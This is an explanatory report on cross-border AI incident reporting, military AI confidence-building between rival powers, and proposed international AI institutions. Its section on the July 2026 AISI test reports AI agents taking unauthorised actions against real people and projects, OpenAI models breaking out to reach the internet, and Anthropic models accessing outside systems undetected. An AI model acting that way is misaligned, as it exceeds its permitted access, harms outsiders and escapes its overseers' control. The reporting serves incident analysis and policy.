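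The country where an aircraft accident happens must investigate it and notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. Each of them may send a representative. The investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible, and an authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply. The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also bars the use of the investigators' reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

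A quick warning about a failure is of limited use if the diagnosis behind it is incomplete. Indonesia led the investigation of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, and the United States took part as the country of design. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the nose kept going down. The directive did not mention MCAS, the program responsible, and a second MAX crashed four months later.

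The Indonesian investigators also found that another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before and had landed safely. That crew's entry in the maintenance log left out the stall warning and how they had stopped the nose-down movement. The engineers therefore missed the real problem, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

Compliance is still uneven after decades of practice. IATA, the airlines' association, has found that about half of final accident reports are missing or years late.

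### Confidential reports of near misses

After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a system for reporting near misses, but pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics about anything they consider unsafe.

At least two analysts read each report. They can phone the reporter for details before removing the name and any other identifying information. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also put a selection of the anonymous reports in a public database. The FAA agrees not to fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations are not protected.

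The system receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million. About a dozen countries, including Britain, China and Singapore, have set up similar ones. Many of the resulting changes are small, such as a corrected chart or a clearer runway marking, and nobody knows how many accidents they have prevented. A team of American regulators and airlines calculated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, though better warning equipment and training also contributed.

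Protecting people who report mistakes can increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment for honest mistakes. Their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

Near misses are useful because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose a fault causes an accident once in every 200 times it appears, and people report one in ten of the harmless cases. An analyst can expect about 20 reports before the first accident, with only about a 5% chance that the accident comes before any report. But if ten countries each receive two of those reports and don't share them, the reports can easily look like coincidence.

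### What exists for AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has done the most to supply a shared definition. Under its definition, an event is an AI incident only if harm occurs. Events that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses, are called hazards. In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, a form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The form covers what happened, when and where, the type and severity of the harm, and who suffered it. It also covers the industry, the data, the model and the task the system was doing.

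If Korea and Singapore both used the form, an analyst could search their records together for, say, every refund agent that had leaked customer data. But the framework is voluntary. It supplies the definition and the fields, but each country decides who must report, to whom, and with what protection.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if the incident is widespread or has disrupted critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first.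 Until it has told the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

The national authority then informs the European Commission, so a warning can reach other EU countries. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform countries outside the EU, such as Korea or Brazil, and it does not cover near misses. It will also apply to few cases before December 2027, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

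The United States has required reporting for machine-learning products longer than any other country. Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which a driverless system, or driver assistance that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Since June 2025 companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or went to hospital. They report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly.

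These reports led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. The agency had found four such crashes in them, including the one that killed Johna Story eleven months earlier. NHTSA has also punished a company for incomplete reporting. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. It later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000.

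For most other uses of AI, the public record comes from volunteers and the press. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, has collected well over a thousand incidents, mainly from news stories, and the OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both can show that a type of failure exists, but journalists seldom hear of near misses and rarely learn which version of a model was running.

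Researchers also find flaws before anything goes wrong. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these researchers use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would set up programmes to receive the reports and promise not to sue researchers who keep to the rules. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw. Sharing reports in this way is especially important for robustness because attacks often transfer between models.

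### Singapore's proposal

Countries that mainly use AI made elsewhere have the most to gain from an international reporting system. Teo (2026) warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that when such AI fails, policymakers may have little insight into how it works. Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* that another Singaporean minister had named incident reporting as an area where countries could agree, a month before Singapore made its proposal.

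At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses use the models every day. "As users, we ourselves encounter serious failures or near misses", he said, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Many of these cases fall outside existing reporting rules.

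Wong proposed a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each one, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports. He presented this as a way to "test what works, identify the practical difficulties" before anyone considers a wider framework. The exchange would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which draws on his published remarks.

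Suppose an AI assistant that drafts hospital letters writes a dose ten times too high, and a nurse in Singapore notices before the letter goes out. Nobody is hurt, so Article 73 would not require a report and no newspaper would cover the error. In the pilot, the hospital could report the product, the date, the task and the error. If hospitals in Korea and Finland had reported the same error, the three countries would know that the fault probably lay in the product and not in one hospital's set-up.

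Users also have less reason than developers to hide a product's faults. But they usually can't see which version of a model answered them or what instructions the supplier had added. Someone has to get those details from the developer, and a voluntary pilot can't force the developer to provide them. Wong drew his comparison from aviation, where people report near misses partly because the law protects them. His plan protects sensitive information but does not yet protect a nurse or an engineer who fears losing their job for reporting a failure.

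Finland and Norway announced after the meeting that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. The September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Wong had endorsed, had already asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. The Paris declaration of 9 November promised shared alerts, and the United States and China have announced their own AI incident channel.

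### Who was told about the July 2026 test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a real case three months before Wong spoke. It had been testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge when they had internet access and some of the developers' safety filters were turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an open-source software project. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and an OpenAI model took two. AISI found no resulting harm.

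AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the activity to 25–28 July. The first person to notice something wrong was a maintainer of the software project, outside the institute, who rejected the agent's submission but had no way of knowing that it came from a government test. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

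AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, worked with it to notify the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties. GitHub suspended the agent's account, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. AISI told the public on 4 August, a week after the alert. It does not say when it informed Anthropic, but by then the company was doing its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

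AISI cited no rule that required it to tell any of these people, and the main AI reporting rules did not clearly apply.

| Rule | What it requires companies to report | Why it probably did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | AISI found no harm, and the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | AISI found no harm |
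| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Deaths or injuries from loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer to escape oversight | Nobody was hurt, and the agent's targets were outsiders |
| NHTSA's standing order | Crashes involving automated driving | No vehicle was involved |

All four rules also place the duty to report on companies, but a government institute ran this test. AISI's private agreements with the developers may have required it to inform them, but that would not have warned anyone else.

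AISI disclosed the incident quickly and in detail, which arguably shows voluntary reporting working, but the disclosure depended on an institute whose purpose is to publish such findings. Carson (2026), who heads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI* that the public should not have to rely on a company's choice to disclose. He wants American law to require companies to report incidents during internal training and testing and to preserve the logs.

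A legal duty to report would still not cover failures that nobody has noticed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems during tests. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a failure would have had no effect until then.

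News of one incident can prompt others to search their records. AISI later scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But publishing the news doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. OpenAI had disclosed an incident on 21 July, four days before the trouble at AISI began. OpenAI's models had broken out to reach the internet, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents access. Even so, an alert to every testing body to reconsider internet access might have prompted AISI to cut off its agents' access in time. AISI later admitted that it had not revisited its decision on access quickly enough.

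The analysis also depended on goodwill. AISI planned an outside review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. For its own three incidents, Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. Annex 13, by contrast, gives investigators a right of access and lets the country that designed the aircraft take part whether or not the airline agrees. On 23 October, nearly three months after the alert, UK AISI published a further analysis of why the model had acted as it did.

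### Why companies might not report, and what could change that

Lawyers may advise a company not to report a failure, because an injured person could use the report in court. Lowenstein Sandler wrote its account of the summer's incidents for companies' general counsel and highlighted the questions of evidence the incidents raised. In aviation, near-miss reports go to a body that cannot punish anyone, and there are limits on how courts can use accident investigations. Denmark's figures suggest that this works for individuals. Nobody has tried it for AI companies on a similar scale, and a company has more to hide than a pilot who misread a clearance. The protection should therefore cover the report but not the underlying facts, so that victims could still use the system's logs to prove their case.

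To protect trade secrets, NHTSA's order lets companies claim confidentiality for the three fields that an outsider studying robustness needs: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has blacked out its written accounts. A stricter design would let the regulator and its foreign partners see everything, and the regulator's staff would write a short neutral description for publication, much as NASA's analysts remove identifying details from reports. Aviation accident reports also contain much technical detail about commercial products, and manufacturers have accepted this for decades.

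Some reports could teach attackers how to repeat an attack. Software companies deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days. This has worked for language models at least once. In August 2023 researchers told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, and published it in November, after the 90 days.

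A flaw that many models share is harder to keep secret. If 30 developers need to know and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the details, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one will. One answer is to tell developers how the attack works and everyone else only which products to stop using for which tasks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share vulnerabilities and threats among themselves. But Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement, and a hospital that depends on an affected model is not a party to it.

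The same failure may also have to be reported twice. If an AI system failed at a European electricity company, the system's provider might have to report it under the AI Act, while the electricity company reported it under cybersecurity law, which requires a first warning within 24 hours. The AI Act reduces some of this overlap. Where another EU law requires an equivalent report, as for medical devices, the provider reports under Article 73 of the Act only if the incident breached fundamental rights. Across borders, countries could accept one form and forward it, much as the country where an aircraft crashes notifies the other countries involved. The OECD designed its reporting fields to make this possible, but no group of countries has yet tried exchanging confidential AI reports this way.

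A single crash can also appear several times in the data, because the carmaker and the vehicle's operator may both report it. A shared case number would solve that.

Poor data quality is the hardest objection to answer, because voluntary reports are not a random sample of failures. Suppose users in one country report 80 per cent of failures and users in another report 10 per cent. If the first country files 40 reports and the second files 10, the first appears to have had four times as many failures, although it had 50 and the second had 100. A government that published a ranking of countries by these totals would also penalize the country that reports honestly.

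NASA uses its reports to find hazards and warns against calculating failure rates from them. A pilot program like Singapore's could do the same, and its analysts could contact the user and the developer to fill in missing details. Estimating rates as well would require data on how often people use each system. Developers can count that but seldom publish it, just as most American robotaxi companies publish no usable mileage.

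## What can rival powers share without helping each other's weapons?

A hospital reveals little that a rival could use when it reports that an AI system wrote the wrong dose, but an army that reports a flaw in its target-recognition software shows its enemies how to defeat that software. Imbrie and Kania described the resulting dilemma in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Great powers that work together to make AI reliable lower the risk of accidents and miscalculation between them, but the same work may help a rival field dependable AI weapons sooner.

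### How a brittle system could set off a crisis

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. He was right, as the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

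That system did not use machine learning, which has its own problems in early warning. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out that developers may lack adequate data on events as rare as a nuclear attack. People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias). Even with a very low error rate, most alarms could be false. A system that checked the sky once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million checks would raise one about every two years. If a real attack came once a century, about 98 of every 100 alarms would be false.

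Ordinary patrols could also cause a crisis. Rival forces regularly meet in places such as the South China Sea. A human officer there can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous boat follows its programming, and its commander cannot foresee every encounter. If it mistakes a fishing vessel for a gunboat and opens fire, the other government has to guess whether somebody ordered the attack. If the boat has lost its radio link, its owner cannot call it back, even after both governments have agreed to stop.

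Governments already find it hard to judge whether an intrusion was an accident. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that had strayed off course, but the US government did not believe this. After an American fighter shot the balloon down, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Human control reduces these dangers but does not remove them. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen in the jet.

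### Testing practice and rules for encounters

Confidence-building measures are steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended war. They include sharing information, allowing inspections, agreeing on rules for encounters and limiting some military operations. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Horowitz and Scharre describe about a dozen possible measures for military AI as options for discussion, without endorsing any.

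Several of Horowitz and Scharre's proposals concern testing. Leaders could publicly insist that their forces test AI thoroughly. They could also publish how they organise the tests without releasing the results, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps the reviews private. Countries could also agree on common standards for testing military AI. Nobody could enforce such standards or verify that a country followed them, so Horowitz and Scharre expect modest benefits. They concede that the main drawback, if the standards worked, is that better testing would make rivals' weapons more reliable.

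Their most ambitious proposal is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Before that agreement, American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two governments banned dangerous manoeuvres, agreed on signals for ships to announce what they were doing, and had officers meet regularly to discuss incidents. A modern version could set similar rules for drones, require countries to give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and provide a hotline.

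Compliance with such rules is easier to verify than compliance with arms control, because anyone nearby can see whether a drone kept its distance, while an inspector cannot see its software from outside. One possible rule is that an autonomous system never fires first. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that the result could be stable if every country followed this rule.

However, a drone can follow this rule only if it recognises an attack correctly. Suppose two navies' drone boats meet 50 times a day, and each boat mistakes a harmless act for an attack once in 10,000 meetings. Boats that followed the rule exactly would still open fire between three and four times a year. An incidents agreement would therefore be much safer if both sides also tested their drones well.

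Earlier agreements have had mixed results. Horowitz and Scharre credit the 1972 accord with reducing the risk of escalation, but dangerous encounters between American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. Countries may also abandon a rule when following it puts them at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, a submarine that surfaced to obey the old rules for stopping merchant ships exposed itself to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

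The remaining proposals include visible markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, zones that autonomous systems must not enter, and a ban on uncrewed vehicles armed with nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing such a vehicle, the underwater drone Poseidon. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* opens with the possibility that a Poseidon gets lost and enters another country's waters.

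### What governments have adopted

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. They promise to give each military AI system well-defined uses, to test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and to be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. This is close to the public commitment to testing that Horowitz and Scharre proposed. But the declaration is not legally binding, it specifies no test method or threshold, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. The first version called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final text dropped that provision.

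China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. Support fell as the texts became more specific. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

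NATO has gone further on testing, but only among allies. In February 2023 its review board for data and AI began work on a certification standard, which it aimed to finish that year. The standard was meant to help companies and armed forces check that new AI projects follow international law and NATO's principles, which include reliability. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO also called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating military AI.

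The agreement on autonomous incidents remains a proposal. The donor-advice charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study related measures and whether the agreement was feasible, according to the charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. At the end of a workshop for the project, one participant believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined.

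### Which research would help a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge a proposed project by whether it would make AI in general more capable in dangerous ways, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

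The table applies these questions to three areas of research. Verification here means checking a claim someone has made about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Evaluation means finding out what a system can do or how safely it behaves.

| Risk | Verification | Shared protocols and standards | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous AI everywhere | Unlikely, though formal proofs can reveal unknown properties | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Small, though developers may train towards a hard test |
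| Greater gain for the rival | Avoidable if both sides already know the claims | Minimal where both know the subject | Real if testers share ways to draw out a model's full abilities |
| Exposure of secrets | Possible, since inspectors may see hardware and security systems | Low if the text stays general | High for cyberattack, low for false or biased answers |
| Opportunity for harm | Hidden backdoors in the checking tools | No direct access, but a country can steer a standard to its own advantage | Low for a joint dataset, higher for joint tests with special access |

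Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation than evaluation or shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre. They do not rule out cooperation in the harder areas or try to measure the benefits of cooperation in any of the four.

That omission matters because the less sensitive areas may also offer less to share. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification is still "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex agents, so rivals may have few working methods to exchange. Their paper is mainly about the safety of advanced civilian AI. In a weapon, reliability is itself a military capability, so the second risk in the table matters more.

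### A test method, a test set and a weakness

General test methods are the easiest thing to share. One such method, AutoAttack, is already public, and Chinese experts help to write the ISO/IEC standards on robustness. Publishing another general method would therefore do little to help a rival's weapons, or to make the rival safer. The main benefit would be that, if both governments used the same procedure, each would know what the other meant when it called a system tested.

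A method for testing a particular weapon is more sensitive. If an army publishes the decoys it uses to test a missile's guidance system, an enemy learns which decoys the army takes seriously and, more usefully, which it has not considered. Governments could publish the steps of a test, such as fixing the pass mark beforehand, but keep the list of decoys secret.

Sharing a test set gives away more. Infrared pictures of a country's warships would help a rival recognise them, and the choice of difficult examples could reveal where the country's software performs poorly. The rival could also train its model on the test pictures, which would inflate the model's score without making it more robust.

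Rivals have a better reason to share pictures and radar records of objects that neither wants to hit, such as airliners, hospital ships and fishing boats. But even this carries a military risk, because a country could train a substitute model on the shared set and use it to design an adversarial pattern that makes a bomber look like an airliner. Such patterns often transfer between models, so this one might fool the rival's system too. The rivals could instead keep their test data private. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure environments in which one party can run another's tests without seeing the data.

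Weaknesses in systems already in service are the hardest to share. A state that discloses a flaw in its own system gives its rival a working attack, which may also work against other weapons. Disclosing a flaw in the rival's system gives up a wartime advantage and may reveal how the state's spies or engineers found it.

Rival powers have a reason to tell each other about flaws that endanger both of them, such as one that makes an early-warning system report an attack when the sun is low. By contrast, a country benefits from keeping secret a flaw that stops an enemy's missile from finding its target. A country could warn its rival that a certain type of sensor falsely reports launches in certain light without explaining how to trigger the fault. The rival might suspect a trick to make it ignore a real attack, so the warning would have to include something the recipient's engineers could check.

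### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments published matching commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used "AI" in both places, but the difference is mostly in vocabulary because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange would take place by November according to the White House, and in November according to the Chinese text. Neither commitment defines an incident or specifies whether military systems count.

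China's Foreign Ministry also said that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more for weapons than the AI channel would, but the two sides had only promised to sign it, and the Chinese statement gave few details.

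These commitments build on earlier contacts. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. This agreement comes closest to one of Horowitz and Scharre's nuclear proposals, and is narrower but clearer than anything the two countries announced in 2026.

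Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account repeated that AI should remain under human control, a position from its September statement, which Stan (2026) had reported in *‘Always under human control’*.

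The most specific claim about weapons came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. Neither has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

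Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's formula would leave out much of the danger. A patrol boat that fires on a fishing vessel is probably not taking "major" military action, yet it could start a crisis. Human involvement also doesn't ensure that the software is robust. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong classification.

The incident channel could help with a stray drone if someone answers and believes the caller. But a government that had sent the drone deliberately would also call it an accident, so if American officials thought the two equally likely, China's explanation alone would not change their minds. Suppose China could also send the drone's log, and could convincingly fake one for one deliberate intrusion in five. A convincing log would then raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 83 per cent. For this to work, the two sides would have to agree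 beforehand what each drone should record.

Politics leaves limited room for such details. In September, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs on AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The United States also tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Should cooperation stop at allies?

The case for cooperating only with allies rests on the fact that an unreliable weapon is hard to use. Imbrie and Kania note that armed forces may adopt AI more slowly because it is difficult to test. A country that helps a rival with testing may remove that obstacle, and the rival's systems would then be in service for longer.

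Sharing testing practice could increase the number of accidents even if it made each system safer, because a rival might deploy its systems sooner. Suppose a rival's early-warning system has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a serious crisis, and shared testing practice would halve it. Without help, the rival would deploy the system in seven years, so it would be in service for three of the next ten years, with about a 6 per cent chance of a crisis in that time. With help, the rival would deploy it in two years, and the chance over eight years of service would be about 8 per cent. Halving the yearly risk reduces accidents only if the time in service less than doubles. A more dependable weapon would also do more damage in a war.

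Allies, by contrast, want each other's weapons to work. They can exchange real pictures of their aircraft and inspect each other's test results, and they often fight side by side, as the British and Americans did in 2003. Promises between rivals are also less equal because, as Horowitz and Scharre observe, democracies are in many cases more likely to comply with agreements they sign. A democracy that held back because it trusted a rival's promise could be at a disadvantage.

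The opposing argument is that no country can avoid the effects of a rival's accident. In 1983 the United States could do nothing about a false alarm in the Soviet Union because it did not know the alarm had happened, and American lives depended on a Soviet officer's judgement. A rival's brittle weapon may fail to fire, but it may also fire at the wrong time. The damage could spread beyond the countries involved. *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable* (Tarraf, 2019) argues that a single spectacular failure of a safety-critical system could halt the adoption of AI and public support for it.

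The rival may also deploy its systems before they are reliable. Armies that fear falling behind have a reason to cut testing short, and CSET says Russia has already fielded uncrewed, AI-enabled weapons in Syria. If the system in the example would enter service in two years with or without help, shared testing would cut the ten-year risk from about 15 per cent to 8. Whether to help therefore depends partly on how long the rival is willing to wait, which outsiders can only estimate.

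Whether sharing helps a rival's weapons also depends on what is shared. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices made an unauthorised explosion less likely without making a missile more accurate. Robustness is harder to separate from performance. For example, a system that watches 990 airliners and 10 bombers might find 9 of the bombers and mistake 10 of the airliners for bombers. A more robust recognition model might find all 10 bombers and mistake only one airliner. A rule that the system must hold fire when its confidence is low might also cut the mistakes to one, but the system would then find only 7 bombers.

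A country has good reason to help a rival with the hold-fire rule but keep the better model for itself and its allies. CSET would begin with common definitions and a shared understanding of core concepts. If early steps worked, American, Chinese and Russian experts could then explore fail-safe mechanisms and algorithms that supervise other software. Such safeguards seem the most promising subject for technical cooperation between rivals, although sharing them would carry some military risk. An enemy who knew exactly when a system held fire could disguise its bombers to keep the system's confidence too low to fire, so governments would have to share a safeguard's design but not the settings they use.

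## Which institution could hold the work together?

Government institutes test models together, ISO and IEC publish methods, and sector regulators approve aircraft, cars and medical devices. No organisation connects their results, so the others may never learn of a weakness that one of them finds. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several institutions that might connect them. Five questions help to compare these proposals: who would test systems, who would set the pass mark, who would receive reports of failures, what would happen to those who refused to take part, and who would remain outside.

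### A neutral research hub

In *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, which Diplomatic Courier republished in June 2019, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger proposed that Switzerland host an international centre for basic AI research. They worried that AI expertise was concentrated in a few large companies, and that machine-learning systems still lacked robustness and could cause accidents their designers had not foreseen. The hub would employ leading researchers, study technical and social risks, help develop norms and train people.

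A hub like this could build things that no single company will pay for, such as the $10 million library of driving scenarios described earlier. If 20 governments split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000, and researchers everywhere could check whether the scenarios were realistic. But the hub would have no right to examine a company's product and no pass mark to judge the product by, so a company could ignore the hub without penalty.

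Switzerland is due to host an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 written submissions about the summit. Many contributors wanted practical, reusable tools, such as audit templates, instead of another declaration, and the summary advises against a universal treaty process. Some respondents thought Switzerland's credibility came more from durable institutions, such as its financial regulator, than from neutrality. Some also pointed out that the country lacks computing capacity certified for private or regulated work. A hub would need such capacity if it tested medical software on patients' scans.

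### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more powerful body, the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify countries, and each country would license and inspect its own developers. The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. The proposal is modeled on international regulation of aviation, shipping and money laundering.

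Suppose a country exports $10 billion worth of medical scanners and driver-assistance units a year, all containing AI, at a 10 per cent profit. To get a certificate, it would first have to pass a licensing law. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring a licence for developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would have to send the national regulator their plans before training began. IAIO assessors would then judge whether the regulator was doing its job.

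Suppose the new regulator and the stricter rules would cost this country $450 million a year. If 60 per cent of its exports went to certified countries, staying out would cost it $600 million in lost profit, so it would have good reason to join. At 40 per cent, it would lose $400 million and could reasonably stay out. Even at 60 per cent, it would do better outside if it could sell half of the blocked goods elsewhere at the same profit, because its loss would fall to $300 million. The scheme therefore depends on large markets joining early.

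Certification might not be enough to protect a country's exports. The import rule covers the whole supply chain, so members would also have to turn away a scanner from a certified country if it contains a model from an uncertified country. A customs officer cannot see which model is inside a scanner and would have to rely on the maker's records. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

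They also address a common weakness of international agreements, in which each member hopes another will take on the burden of punishing an offender. Under the strongest version of their plan, a country would have to put the import ban into its own law to be certified, so a member that stopped applying it would risk losing access to the others' markets. They concede that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

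A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while a country with leading developers would do its own inspections to protect their secrets. Other countries would then depend on that country's regulator to examine the products. An IAIO assessor would check the regulator's laws and competence, but the Boeing 737 MAX showed that even an experienced regulator can miss a dangerous design.

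### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. The body would design tests and decide which models were advanced enough to need them. It would probably get most of its money from the industry, but its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

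Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen, which would make it harder to train a model specifically to pass them.

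Other company leaders agreed that outsiders should test frontier models but disagreed about who should have the final say. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage. Altman's proposal resembles the IAIO, except that one country would lead it.

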